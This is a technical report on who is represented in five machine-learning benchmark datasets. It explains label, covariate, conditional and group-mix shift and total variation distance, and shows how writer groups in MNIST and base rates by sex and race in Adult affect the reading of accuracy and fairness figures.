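# Demographic composition and distribution shift in five benchmark datasets: Adult, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FairFace

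## The five datasets and the kinds of difference between groups

Machine-learning researchers test whether a model is fair or robust by comparing its error rates for different groups on benchmark datasets, which are public collections of examples with known answers. Five are often used for this: Adult, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FairFace. Adult is a table of American workers and their incomes. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, on this dataset and measured 85% accuracy overall but 92.7% for women. Models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, so this result could reflect a real benefit to women or a peculiarity of the dataset.

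Deciding between the two requires knowing who is in the table and how incomes are distributed within each group. Interpreting a fairness figure from any of the other four datasets requires the same kind of information.

### The five datasets

Adult has 48,842 rows, one per person, and 14 attributes that include age, sex and race. The task is to predict whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. According to UCI's *Adult* (1996), the entry in the online repository that distributes the file, Barry Becker extracted the rows from the 1994 Census database and kept only people over 16 who worked some hours and had an income above $100. Ding and colleagues traced the rows more specifically to the 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness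 from 2014 to 2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, more than of any other dataset. The four image datasets also appear in the survey, each in at most seven articles.

MNIST consists of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and the task is to name the digit. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the images to an older, larger collection of handwriting by Census Bureau employees and high school students. The MNIST files label each image with its digit but don't identify who wrote it.

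Fashion-MNIST has the same image size and split as MNIST so that researchers can swap one for the other. Its 70,000 images show products from the online shop Zalando in ten classes of 7,000, such as trousers, sandals and bags. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) report that the products came from the men's, women's, children's and neutral ranges. These files also contain only each picture and its class.

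CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They fall into ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 6,000 images in each. No class shows people, and the dataset has no demographic attribute to recover. In the binary version that Krizhevsky describes on the dataset's web page, each image takes up 3,073 bytes, one for the class and the rest for pixels.

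FairFace is a collection of face photographs, most of them from Flickr, with labels for race (seven groups), gender and age. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, give its size as 108,501 images, but the public files contain 97,698, which Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace* lists as 86,744 training and 10,954 validation images. FairFace has no single task, since a model can learn to predict any of the three attributes.

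### Groups, target labels and base rates

For all five datasets, X is the input, such as a row of census answers or the pixels of an image, and Y is the target label, which a model has to predict. A is an attribute the researcher chooses for comparison, such as sex, race or type of writer. A group is the set of examples that share a value of A, and P(X, Y | A=a) is the distribution of inputs and target labels within group a.

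For a yes-or-no target, a group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label, P(Y=1 | A=a). In Adult, 23.93% of all rows have an income above $50,000, according to the *uci census codebook*, a copy of the file's original documentation. A single group can have a much higher or lower rate. When the target has more than two values, such as the ten digits in MNIST, the distribution P(Y | A=a) replaces the base rate.

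Researchers can also group examples by several attributes at once. An intersectional cell is the set of examples that have the same value for each of these attributes. *FairSplit* (2026) is a paper on fair classification that uses Adult and FairFace among other datasets. It forms four such cells from gender and age in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, and the smallest cell makes up 5% of the data.

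The choice of A and Y varies across studies. Most work on Adult uses sex as a grouping attribute, but *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) uses gender as the target label on FairFace, with race and age as the sensitive attributes. The same paper also uses CIFAR-10, which records nothing about people, so each object class serves as a group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) likewise treats each MNIST digit as a group, and removes about nine tenths of the eights to create a minority.

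When classes serve as groups, accuracy by group is the same as accuracy by class. Every member of a group has the same target label, so Y does not vary within the group. Such results can show how a method performs on a rare class, but they are weak evidence about groups of people, because a group of people nearly always includes members with different target labels.

### A population as a mixture of groups

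If every example belongs to exactly one group, the population is a mixture of the group distributions, weighted by the size of each group:

P(X, Y) = Σₐ P(A=a) · P(X, Y | A=a)

The overall error of a model follows the same pattern:

overall error = Σₐ P(A=a) · error in group a

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) use this decomposition in *Representation Matters* to study how the composition of training data affects each group. Suppose that a model errs on 5% of a group that makes up four fifths of the population, and on 20% of a group that makes up the remaining fifth. The overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If the two groups were equal in size, the same model would have an overall error of 12.5%, although its error rate on each group would be unchanged. In the original population, an overall error of 8% could also result from no errors in the large group and a 40% error rate in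 the small one.

Rolf and colleagues distinguish each group's share of the population from its share of the training set. The weights in the formula are the groups' shares of the population on which the model is evaluated. The training set shares affect what the model learns, and so its error on each group. Collecting more data from a small group can therefore lower the model's error on that group without changing the group's weight in the formula.

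The formula holds for accuracy and for any other measure that is an average over all examples. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, instead requires weighting each group by its share of all positive predictions. Even a large group therefore has little effect on overall precision if it rarely receives a positive prediction.

### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into factors in two equivalent ways, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out:

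P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

The version that starts from P(Y) suits problems in which the label causes the input, as an illness causes symptoms, and the version that starts from P(X) suits problems in which the input causes the label. Three of the four shifts below concern these factors, and the fourth, group-mix shift, concerns the weights in the mixture formula. Each shift is a difference between two populations.

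- Label shift: P(Y) differs and P(X | Y) stays the same. Flu is more common in January than in July but produces the same symptoms.
- Covariate shift: P(X) differs and P(Y | X) stays the same. One town has older houses than the next, but a house of a given age and size sells for the same price in both.
- Conditional shift: P(Y | X) differs. A clerk with the same schooling and the same hours was less likely to earn $50,000 in 1994 than thirty years later.
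- Group-mix shift: P(A) differs and P(X, Y | A) stays the same. A clinic starts to see more elderly patients, while its elderly and its younger patients are each much like those it saw before.

The names for these shifts vary between papers. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis, also calls label shift "prior probability shift". It uses "concept shift" only for a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays fixed, and calls group-mix shift "sub-population shift". *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, calls a change in the proportions of groups "demographic shift".

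The survey also defines the shifts more loosely. It counts any change in P(X) as covariate shift and any change in P(Y) as label shift, with no condition on the other factor. Flu season is then both, because coughing and flu are both more common in January. The strict definitions are more useful in practice. Strict label shift requires P(X | Y) to stay the same, which in this example means that the symptoms of flu are stable. A doctor who knows this can adjust a diagnosis to the season without relearning what flu looks like.

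Even under the strict definitions, the same difference between populations can be both label shift and conditional shift. For example, suppose 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people have a certain symptom. In a population where half the people are ill, someone with the symptom has an 80% chance of being ill. Where only a fifth are ill, the chance is 50%, since 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2 are equal. This is label shift because P(X | Y) is identical in the two populations, but the same input now calls for a different prediction. Label shift also changes P(Y | X) whenever the input leaves real doubt about the label, so a difference in P(Y | X) does not rule out label shift as the underlying cause.

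Two groups of people may handwrite each digit equally often but shape some digits differently, so that P(Y) is the same for both groups but P(X | Y) is not. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) calls this presentation shift. If the digit is still clear from every image, P(Y | X) is the same for both groups and the case counts as covariate shift. But if one group's 1 looks like the other group's 7, the case is a conditional shift, because the correct label depends on who wrote the digit.

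### Differences between groups and changes over time

All of these definitions compare two populations, but papers differ in which two. Pfohl and colleagues compare groups inside one dataset, such as women and men in the same survey year. The 2024 survey compares a model's training data with the data it meets later. A difference of one kind does not imply the other. Women and men in Adult can have very different incomes even if the test rows resemble the training rows perfectly. A model can also be equally accurate for every group at release and then perform poorly for all of them when conditions change.

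This distinction affects how to interpret a gap in accuracy. Pfohl and colleagues argue that if groups have different distributions, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal accuracy across them, even when nothing changes between training and use. Retraining on newer data would not remove such a gap. Their analysis also indicates that knowing the group, A, generally helps a model predict Y under label shift or conditional shift between groups, but not under covariate shift, where A adds no information about Y once X is known.

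Group-mix shift links the two questions because it is a change between populations, such as from training data to later data, that matters only if the groups differ. If P(X, Y | A=a) were identical for all groups, the mixture formula would give the same P(X, Y) whatever the weights.

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) study training data with a majority and a minority group, and test data with equal numbers of both, which is a group-mix shift. They call one version "label shift", because the groups are the two classes, and another "group-covariate shift", because the groups differ in P(X) but share the same P(Y | X). "Group-covariate" describes how the groups differ from each other, while their proportions change between training and test. Naming the populations being compared avoids confusing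 these differences, as in "label shift between women and men" or "label shift between the training data and later data".

### Total variation distance

The size of a difference needs a measure as well as a name. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a finite list of labels it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

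TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, with the sum over all labels y

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share nothing. Chatterji and colleagues define the overlap between two group distributions as 1 minus TV. An invented example shows the arithmetic. The groups are the pupils of two schools, and the three labels are ways of getting to school.

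| Label | School a | School b | Absolute difference | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 20% |
| Takes the bus | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 30% |
| Comes by car | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 20% |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 60 points | 70% |

Half of 60 points gives a TV of 0.30 and an overlap of 0.70. Adding the smaller shares in the last column gives the same overlap. The TV also determines how well someone can guess a pupil's school from how the pupil travels. Suppose that someone picks one of the two schools by a coin toss, then picks a pupil there at random, and reveals only how the pupil travels. The best strategy is to guess school a for walkers and school b for everyone else, which is right 65% of the time. In general, the best strategy's success rate is one half plus half the TV.

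With only two labels, TV is the difference between the two groups' base rates. Groups with base rates of 30% and 12% have a TV of 0.18 and an overlap of 0.82.

TV describes data but is a poor predictor of a model's error. According to the 2021 thesis, guarantees derived from TV are generally too loose to be useful for predicting performance on new data. In real datasets, TV must also be estimated from samples, which is easy for a handful of labels but hard for images.

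### Three meanings of "overlap"

Writers on groups use "overlap" for three different things. One is the overlap of target labels, which is 1 minus the TV between P(Y | A=a) and P(Y | A=b), as in the school example. *Measures of overlap of income distributions of white and negro families* (Weitzman, 1970) applied the word to income by race, which is close to the question that Adult raises.

Feature overlap is the same calculation for the inputs, 1 minus the TV between P(X | A=a) and P(X | A=b). Chatterji and colleagues proved that when feature overlap is small, the number of examples from the minority group limits how well any learning method can perform in the worst case, because examples from the majority provide little information about the inputs typical of the minority.

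Two groups can have a label overlap of 1 and a feature overlap of 0. This happens if two hospitals treat the same mix of illnesses but each prints its own name in the corner of every X-ray, although the lungs in the pictures may look alike. Feature overlap can also be higher than label overlap. If two groups of employees have the same distribution of qualifications and experience but different pay, feature overlap is 1 and label overlap is lower.

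The strict definitions of shift limit such combinations. Under label shift, the two groups' inputs differ only because their labels do, so feature overlap cannot be lower than label overlap. The two hospitals cannot be a case of label shift because their feature overlap is the lower of the two. Under covariate shift, the labels differ only because the inputs do, so label overlap cannot be lower than feature overlap.

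The third use of the word concerns demographic categories, where one person could fit two of them. Kärkkäinen and Joo give the example of Asian immigrants in Latin America, who can be of Latino ethnicity, while FairFace assigns each face a single race. This report calls this category ambiguity. Krizhevsky means that CIFAR-10 lacks such ambiguity when he writes that it has "no overlap between automobiles and trucks". The two classes exclude each other, and neither includes pickup trucks.

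Category ambiguity is independent of the other two measures. For example, if two race groups have the same proportion of women, their label overlap is 1 when gender is the target, however easily annotators can tell the groups apart. Ambiguity does affect the mixture formula, which requires every example to belong to exactly one group. A dataset can meet that requirement by assigning each person to one group, but the size and error rate of each group then depend on how annotators classify people who could fit either.

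## Finding groups that the files do not record: MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The mixture formula requires a group for every example, but the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST files don't record one. MNIST's digits come from two real groups of people, and anyone can now look up which group wrote each digit, though some researchers add an artificial group, such as a colour for each digit. For Fashion-MNIST, the published documentation shows only which ranges of products went into the dataset as a whole.

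### Two groups of writers

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau wanted software that could read handwritten census forms, and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help evaluate it. NIST designed a sample form with boxes for digits and letters. Each writer had to fill in 130 digits, 13 of each from 0 to 9 (Wagstaff, 2026, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*).

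Of 3,400 permanent Census field workers, 2,100 returned the form, and NIST published their characters as training data. The test data came from 500 high school students in Maryland, who completed a similar form as a short exercise in class. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes both collections. It reports on an event for which 26 organisations ran their software on the students' characters.

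The two groups differ in age, occupation and why they took part. The Census workers could ignore the form, and more than a third did, while the students had no choice. Wilkinson and colleagues suspected that the workers who replied were more motivated, and that the students' attitude was closer to that of the general public filling in a census form. "Type of writer" therefore combines several attributes, and a gap between the groups cannot be attributed to age alone.

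### NIST's comparison of the two collections

Most participants in the 1992 conference remarked that the students' characters seemed harder to read than the Census workers'. Grother (1993) tested this impression in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*. He took digits written by 500 Census workers and by the 500 students and divided each set into ten blocks of 50 writers. His classifier compared each new digit with stored examples and gave the closest ones the most weight.

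To measure error within a group, Grother split its 500 writers into ten blocks of 50. He stored the digits from nine blocks, tested the classifier on the tenth, and repeated this until every block had been tested. To measure error across groups, he stored the digits of 450 writers from one group and tested the classifier on all 500 writers in the other.

| Source of training digits | Error on Census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
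|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

When trained on Census workers' digits, the classifier made four times as many errors on students as on other Census workers. When trained on students' digits, its error was about the same for both groups. Grother concluded that the students' digits include most of the Census workers' styles, plus others that are rare among Census workers. The pixels of the students' digits also varied 11% more, which supports this conclusion without relying on a classifier. However, the students' digits do not fully cover the Census workers' styles, because the classifier's error on Census workers was twice as high when it was trained on students as when it was trained on other Census workers.

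Total variation distance cannot capture this asymmetry because the distance between the students' digits and the Census workers' digits is the same in both directions. How much performance drops when a model is trained on the wrong group depends heavily on which group that is.

Everyone wrote the same number of each digit on the form, so the two groups have nearly the same P(Y) and a label overlap close to 1. They differ in P(X | Y), which makes this a presentation shift. Grother's example is the European seven with a bar through its stem, which was far more common among the students. A table of label counts would not show this difference, because sevens make up about the same share of the digits in both groups.

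Kodak submitted two systems to the conference that differed only in their training data. One used the Census workers' digits, and the other used the same digits plus some crossed sevens. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, adding the crossed sevens reduced the error on the students' digits from 4.7% to 4.1%. That is nearly 400 fewer mistakes among 58,646 digits, a reduction of about a seventh.

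### The confound: two ways of cutting out the digits

The comparison is seriously flawed because NIST used an older segmentation program for the Census workers' forms and a newer one for the students'. Segmentation cuts a form into single characters so that a classifier can read them. Five hundred forms should yield up to 65,000 digits. The older program produced 53,449 usable digits, and the newer one produced 58,646.

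The older program failed mainly on digits that touched each other. If people who join their digits also write them less clearly, the program removed many of the Census workers' least legible digits, and their handwriting looks neater in the data than it was. These failures could also partly explain why crossed sevens are scarce, since a long bar is more likely to touch the next digit.

The letters in the two collections provide some evidence on whether students simply wrote less legibly. If they did, their letters should also be harder to read. When Grother trained on Census workers' capitals, the error rose from 14.2% on Census workers' capitals to 19.4% on students'. But when he trained on students' capitals, the error also rose, from 16.5% on students' capitals to 19.3% on Census workers'. Lower-case letters gave a similar result, and neither group's were clearly harder. The two groups'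 letters were different, with no sign that either set included the full range of writing in the other.

Grother therefore called the explanation based on writer populations "only a possible conclusion" and suggested segmenting the Census forms again with the newer program. The error rates in the table are good evidence that the two collections differ, but weaker evidence that the two groups of people do. The same problem can occur in any dataset whose groups were processed differently, for example if one hospital's scans come from an older machine.

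### Why MNIST's makers mixed the groups

NIST recommended the students' characters as a test set, and some researchers followed this advice for years. *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2010) used them for testing and described them as the most difficult part of NIST's collection. Such a test usefully measures how well a system copes with a new kind of writer, but it combines errors due to the general difficulty of reading digits with errors due to the change of group.

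LeCun, Cortes and Burges, who made MNIST, explain on their web page *The MNIST Database* that they wanted conclusions that did not depend on which collection was used for training and which for testing. They therefore aimed for equal numbers of digits from each group in both the training and test sets, and made sure that no writer appeared in both. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) did much the same for *EMNIST*, a larger dataset that adds letters, because they doubted that the two groups were similar enough for NIST's original split.

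Mixing the two groups of writers removed the difference in their proportions between the training and test data. The groups themselves remained as different as before, and each has a weight of one half in the overall error. Students wrote only 15% of the 402,953 digits in NIST's full collection. Neither one half nor 15% represents the share of teenagers, or of careless writers, in any real population.

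*Kannada-MNIST* (2019) shows how much the choice of writers can affect a test. The dataset contains Kannada-script digits written by 65 volunteers. When its maker split the images at random, models reached more than 99% accuracy, as they do on MNIST. The published version instead reserves the eight writers with the highest difficulty scores for the test set. In the scoring, which used three of the ten digits, accuracy on sevens was 96% for the training writers and 74% for the test writers.

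### How Yadav and Bottou recovered the writers

NIST's files identify the writer of each digit, but MNIST's makers distributed their images without this information or a link to the originals. Yadav and Bottou restored the link by rebuilding MNIST from NIST's images. They worked from some old code that one of them remembered and a two-paragraph description of the original procedure, which was vague about how to crop, shrink and centre the digits.

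They wrote software that followed the description, ran it on NIST's images and compared the output with MNIST. Many digits have similar shapes, so they matched images by fine details such as the grey pixels at the edge of a stroke. One early match was the lightest zero in their version, which was also the lightest zero in MNIST. Each match helped them correct the software, and the corrected software produced more matches. An algorithm then paired the two training sets image by image, and the worst-matched pairs revealed further errors to fix.

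In the final version, QMNIST, 59,853 of the 60,000 training images line up with their MNIST counterparts and the other 147 are one pixel off. A neural network trained on MNIST had an error of 0.82% on the official test images and 0.81% on the reconstructed ones. The match is close enough to treat QMNIST's writer records as those of MNIST.

These records show that students wrote every even-numbered image among the first 58,100 training images, and Census workers wrote the rest of the training set. In the test set, students wrote the first 5,001 images and Census workers the remaining 4,999. The students' test images come from a pool of 250 writers, but only 48 people wrote the Census half, about 104 digits each. Yadav and Bottou note that the Census images are very clean and contribute little to the total test error.

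LeCun and colleagues' web page gives the opposite order, with the cleaner Census digits in the first half of the test set. Yadav and Bottou's account is more reliable because they matched individual images, while the web page gives only a general description. A researcher who relied on the web page would swap the error rates of the students and the Census workers.

### Splitting the test error by group

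With these records, anyone who has a digit classifier can calculate its error for each group of writers:

1. Load the QMNIST test set with its extended labels, which give the digit, the writer and the NIST batch for each image. Its first 10,000 images correspond to the MNIST test set.
2. Assign the images in batch hsf_4 to the students and all others to the Census workers. The totals should be 5,001 and 4,999.
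3. Calculate the error rate in each group. The average of the two rates, weighted by group size, must equal the overall error.
4. Repeat the calculation for each digit separately. A gap that appears only for sevens suggests a difference in style, while a gap across all ten digits suggests a general difference in legibility or in segmentation.
5. Calculate the error rate for each writer, since a few people may account for most of a group's mistakes. The result for Census workers depends on 48 people's handwriting, so a confidence interval that treats the 4,999 images as independent will be too narrow.
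6. Repeat the analysis on the full QMNIST test set of 60,000 images, which includes 50,000 that MNIST's makers prepared but never released. By Wagstaff's count this set has 535 writers, which leaves about 285 Census workers after subtracting the 250 students.

The full set may give somewhat higher error rates. The network with 0.82% error on the official test images had 1.08% error on the other 50,000. Students wrote about half the images in each set, so the proportion of students does not explain the increase.

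The mixture formula shows how large a gap between groups could be consistent with the overall figure. An error of 0.82% is 82 mistakes in 10,000 images. If all of them were on students' digits, the students' error would be 1.64%, twice the published figure. If students then made up about 15% of the test set, as in NIST's full collection, the same network's overall error would be 0.24%. This is the extreme case, and the true split is probably less uneven.

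No one appears to have published the split. Yadav and Bottou give no number to support their remark about the Census workers' images. Wilkinson and colleagues plotted each system's error by writer in 1992, but all the writers in that test were students. Wagstaff wrote in April 2026 that it was still an open question which writers or collection methods make the digits harder to classify. The calculation needs only public files and a trained model, so the lack of a result is probably due more to low interest than to technical difficulty.

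The labels in QMNIST do not include a writer's sex, exact age or schooling. Guessing these attributes from the handwriting is unlikely to work. *Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics* (2020) presents a collection that records facts about its writers. In tests on people who were not in the training data, no model predicted these characteristics better than a naive guess.

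### ZIP codes: groups that differ in what they write

Groups can also differ in which digits they need to write. Residents of one region repeatedly use the same few postal codes, so a classifier that is weak on certain digits will serve some regions worse than others. Wagstaff used the QMNIST writer records to test this with five-digit US ZIP codes.

She drew 10,000 codes at random from the list of valid ones. For each code she picked a random writer from a pool reserved for testing and assembled the code from that person's digits. A prediction counted as correct only if all five digits were right, since one wrong digit can send a letter to the wrong place. She then grouped the codes by their first two digits, which define a geographical sector.

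A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, misread 2.1% of single MNIST digits and 7.0% of ZIP codes. Its error rate by sector ranged from 1% in one part of Massachusetts to 13% in Puerto Rico. A small neural network misread fewer ZIP codes overall, at 3.0%, and its error rate ranged from 0% in Vermont to 8% in Los Angeles. Its error rate was 11 percentage points lower than the support vector machine's in Puerto Rico, but 5 points higher in a sector that Wagstaff places in Colorado and Wyoming. She suggests that a postal service might want to use different models in different places.

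Wagstaff assigned writers to codes at random, so handwriting in this test does not differ systematically between Puerto Rico and Massachusetts. Only the frequency of each digit differs by sector. For single digits, this is label shift between sectors, with P(X | Y) held constant by design. The experiment therefore does not measure how people in Puerto Rico actually write.

The range of error across sectors is also weaker evidence of regional differences than it looks. There are about 100 sectors, so each has about 100 test codes on average. If the support vector machine had the same 7% error everywhere, chance alone would still produce errors of 1% or 2% in some sectors and 13% or 14% in others, and the published range is no wider than that. Some regions may well have a higher error, but showing it would take many more codes per sector. Wagstaff's software can generate them from the existing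 digits, although reusing the same images would not add new handwriting.

The experiment may also contain a group-mix shift. If the five digits were independent and each had the MNIST error rate, the support vector machine would have misread 9.9% of codes, but it misread only 7.0%. Wagstaff attributes the difference to digit frequencies and to how well the classifier reads each digit. The mix of writers could be another reason. Students wrote half of the MNIST test images, but they make up only about 14% of the writers in the ZIP-code pool, assuming that she divided the writers not used in MNIST evenly between training and testing. Her software accepts any list of writers, so running it with students only and then with Census workers only would show whether the mix matters.

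### Product ranges in Fashion-MNIST

The groups in Fashion-MNIST are groups of products, which have a gender only in the sense that a shop markets them to men or women. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many products they took from each of Zalando's men's, women's, children's and neutral ranges, and the files contain no product numbers linking the images to Zalando's catalogue. MNIST could be reconstructed as QMNIST because NIST had published its original images with writer records. A similar reconstruction of Fashion-MNIST would need Zalando's original pictures and product records.

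The class names are a poor guide to which range a product came from. Few of the 7,000 dresses probably came from the men's range, but a girl's dress presumably belongs to the children's range, so "dress" does not imply "women's". Most of the other classes, such as sneakers, shirts, coats and bags, could come from any range. The shop's overall stock would not help either, because Xiao and colleagues chose equal numbers from each class regardless of how many the shop sold.

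Even if every dress came from the women's range, comparing accuracy on dresses with accuracy on shirts would show only which garment is easier to recognise. A researcher comparing women's and men's clothing would need to compare women's shirts with men's shirts, but the files do not distinguish them.

Labelling the images by eye would be difficult because the conversion removed clues such as size and colour. Xiao and colleagues scaled each picture so that its longest side was 28 pixels, which makes a child's T-shirt as large as an adult's. They also removed colour and left out white products because these hardly showed against the pale background. If white items are more common in some ranges than in others, the omission changed the mix of ranges by an unknown amount.

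### Near-duplicates and doubtful labels

Suppose that Zalando released the missing product ranges tomorrow. Two known defects would still complicate any comparison between them.

Some test images are almost identical to training images, so a model can classify them correctly from memory. In *Training on Test Data*, Geier (2019) used a neural network to rank pairs of training and test images by similarity, and a person then judged the closest pairs on size, outline, tone and details such as buttons. This process removed 5.98% of the test set. The accuracy of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, fell only from 84.4% to 84.0%, which implies it was right on about 91% of the removed images.

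Near-duplicates have little effect on overall accuracy, but a single product range could have many more of them than average. If a shop sells the same plain T-shirt for men under several brands, accuracy on the men's range would rise without the model having learned more about men's clothing. Geier describes the judgement of similarity as very subjective, so a stricter or looser standard would change the 5.98% figure.

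The other defect is that some class labels are wrong. In *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, Müller and Markert (2019) trained a network on the 60,000 training images and inspected the 180 whose given labels were least likely according to the network. They judged 64 of these labels to be wrong, keeping the original label when in doubt. Because the 180 images were the most suspicious ones, the error rate among them is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole dataset. The 64 errors are a minimum, equal to about 0.1% of the training images.

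Many of the reported mistakes involve dresses, the class that looks most useful for inferring gender. Müller and Markert list 50 examples, 27 of which involve dresses. In 20 of these, the label is shirt, top or pullover, but the reviewers thought the picture showed a dress or possibly a coat. Some of the labels may be correct, because Zalando's staff assigned a class to each product and a separate team checked it, while Müller and Markert had only the small grey images. A long shirt and a short dress can look alike when every garment is scaled to the same height.

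A model that treats two product ranges equally can also show an accuracy gap between them if one range contains more of the easily confused classes. Suppose that a model is right on 70% of shirts and 92% of everything else in both ranges. If shirts make up 30% of the men's products and 5% of the women's, its accuracy is 85.4% for men's products and 90.9% for women's. The 5.5-point gap comes entirely from the mix of classes. Comparing accuracy within each class would avoid this, but for shirts and dresses the comparison would depend on the labels that Müller and Markert found least reliable.

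## Counting labels within each group: Adult

Adult records each person's sex and race, so anyone with the file can count how many members of each group have an income above $50,000, without first recovering the groups as Yadav and Bottou did for MNIST. These counts explain why a model can be 92.7% accurate for women without serving them especially well.

### Income by sex

*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) gives the counts for all 48,842 rows. The base rates in the last column are calculated from these counts.

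| Group | $50,000 or less | Above $50,000 | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 22,732 | 9,918 | 32,650 | 30.4% |
| Women | 14,423 | 1,769 | 16,192 | 10.9% |
| Everyone | 37,155 | 11,687 | 48,842 | 23.9% |

The total variation distance (TV) between the label distributions of men and women is 0.195, the difference between their base rates, and their label overlap is 0.805.

Adult has 5.6 times as many men as women with incomes above $50,000. The file has twice as many men overall, so a man is only 2.8 times as likely as a woman to be in that income group. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) compares raw counts when it notes at least five times as many men as women among highly educated people with high incomes. Such a ratio reflects both the sizes of the groups and their base rates.

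About 7% of the rows lack a value for occupation, type of employer or country of origin, and many researchers delete these rows. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) gives the counts for the 45,222 complete rows. Among these, the base rates are 31.2% for men and 11.4% for women, and the TV is 0.199.

Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that deleting the incomplete rows removes 9.2% of the women but only 6.5% of the men. Just 13% of the people in the deleted rows had an income above $50,000. The effect on TV distance is small, but a paper should still state which version it uses. Le Quy and colleagues' survey gives the ratio of men to women for the full file and the ratio of white to non-white people for the complete rows.

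### Income by race

Many papers reduce race to two groups, white people and everyone else. In the full file, 10,607 of 41,762 white people have an income above $50,000, a base rate of 25.4%. For everyone else, the base rate is 15.3% (1,080 of 7,080). The TV is 0.101 and the label overlap is 0.899, so by this measure incomes differ about half as much by race as by sex.

Zafar and colleagues' table of complete rows keeps the five categories in the file:

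| Race | $50,000 or less | Above $50,000 | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 934 | 369 | 1,303 | 28.3% |
| White | 28,696 | 10,207 | 38,903 | 26.2% |
| Other | 308 | 45 | 353 | 12.7% |
| Black | 3,694 | 534 | 4,228 | 12.6% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 382 | 53 | 435 | 12.2% |

The "non-white" group combines Asian people and Pacific Islanders, who have the highest base rate of any race category, with the three categories that have the lowest. Asian people and Pacific Islanders make up a fifth of the group and raise its average. Between white and Black people alone, the TV is 0.136 and the label overlap is 0.864. The widest gap is probably between white men and non-white women, who differ in both race and sex.

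The smallest categories are too small for fine comparisons. The three lowest base rates differ by about half a percentage point, and chance alone could produce a much larger difference in categories with only 45 or 53 high earners. When Zafar and colleagues trained a classifier to give every race the same share of positive predictions, it did not fully succeed for "Other", which they attributed to the category's small size (0.8% of the data).

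*FairTest* (2015), which presents a program for finding groups with unequal outcomes, provides an independent check on half of the file. It reports that 89% of women, 70% of men, 88% of Black people, 75% of white people and 73% of Asian people are in the lower income class, which agrees with the tables. Fabris and colleagues give 93% for Black people, which does not match either count.

### Accuracy compared with a constant answer

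A program that always answers "below $50,000" is right for 89.1% of the women in Adult. This is the baseline for judging how accurate the logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained is for women. Their model was 91.4% accurate for Black people. The accuracy for men in the table below depends on the assumption that the test data had the same share of men as the whole file.

| Group | Constant answer | Logistic regression | Gain in points | Share of the constant answer's mistakes removed |
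|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76.1% | 85% | 9 | 37% |
| Men | 69.6% | about 81% | about 12 | about 38% |
| Women | 89.1% | 92.7% | 4 | 33% |
| Black people | about 88% | 91.4% | 3 to 4 | about 30% |

The model's accuracy is about 11 points higher for women than for men, but most of its high accuracy for women comes from their low base rate. Compared with always predicting the same label, the model gains less accuracy for women than for men and corrects a smaller share of the errors.

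Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model identifies the women who earn more than $50,000. The true positive rate does this. It is the share of people with the positive label whom a model identifies as positive, and for the constant answer it is zero. Among 1,000 women in Adult, about 109 have the positive label, and a model with 92.7% accuracy makes 73 mistakes. If all 73 were high earners whom the model missed, it would have found only 36 of the 109, so its true positive rate for women could be as low as 33%.

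Le Quy and colleagues report the rates needed to see this in a trained model. Their logistic regression identified 31.9% of high-earning women and 30.1% of high-earning men. Among people below the threshold, it was right for 95.2% of women and 94.3% of men. Accuracy within a group follows from these rates and the base rate:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × true negative rate

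The true negative rate is the share of people with the negative label whom the model classifies correctly. With the base rates from the complete rows, accuracy is 88.0% for women and 74.2% for men. If women had the same base rate as men, accuracy for women would be 75.4%, and the gap would shrink from about 14 percentage points to about one.

For women, this model is slightly less accurate than always predicting low income, which is right for 88.6% of them in the complete rows. Per 1,000 women, the model correctly identifies 36 high earners but wrongly labels 42 lower earners as high earners. Identifying those 36 may still justify the extra mistakes in some uses, but this can't be judged from accuracy alone.

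Ding and colleagues' logistic regression was more accurate for Black people than overall. But when they trained a stronger model, a gradient boosted decision tree, on a reconstructed version of the data, its true positive rate (the share of high earners it identified) was 58.0% for white people and only 46.5% for Black people.

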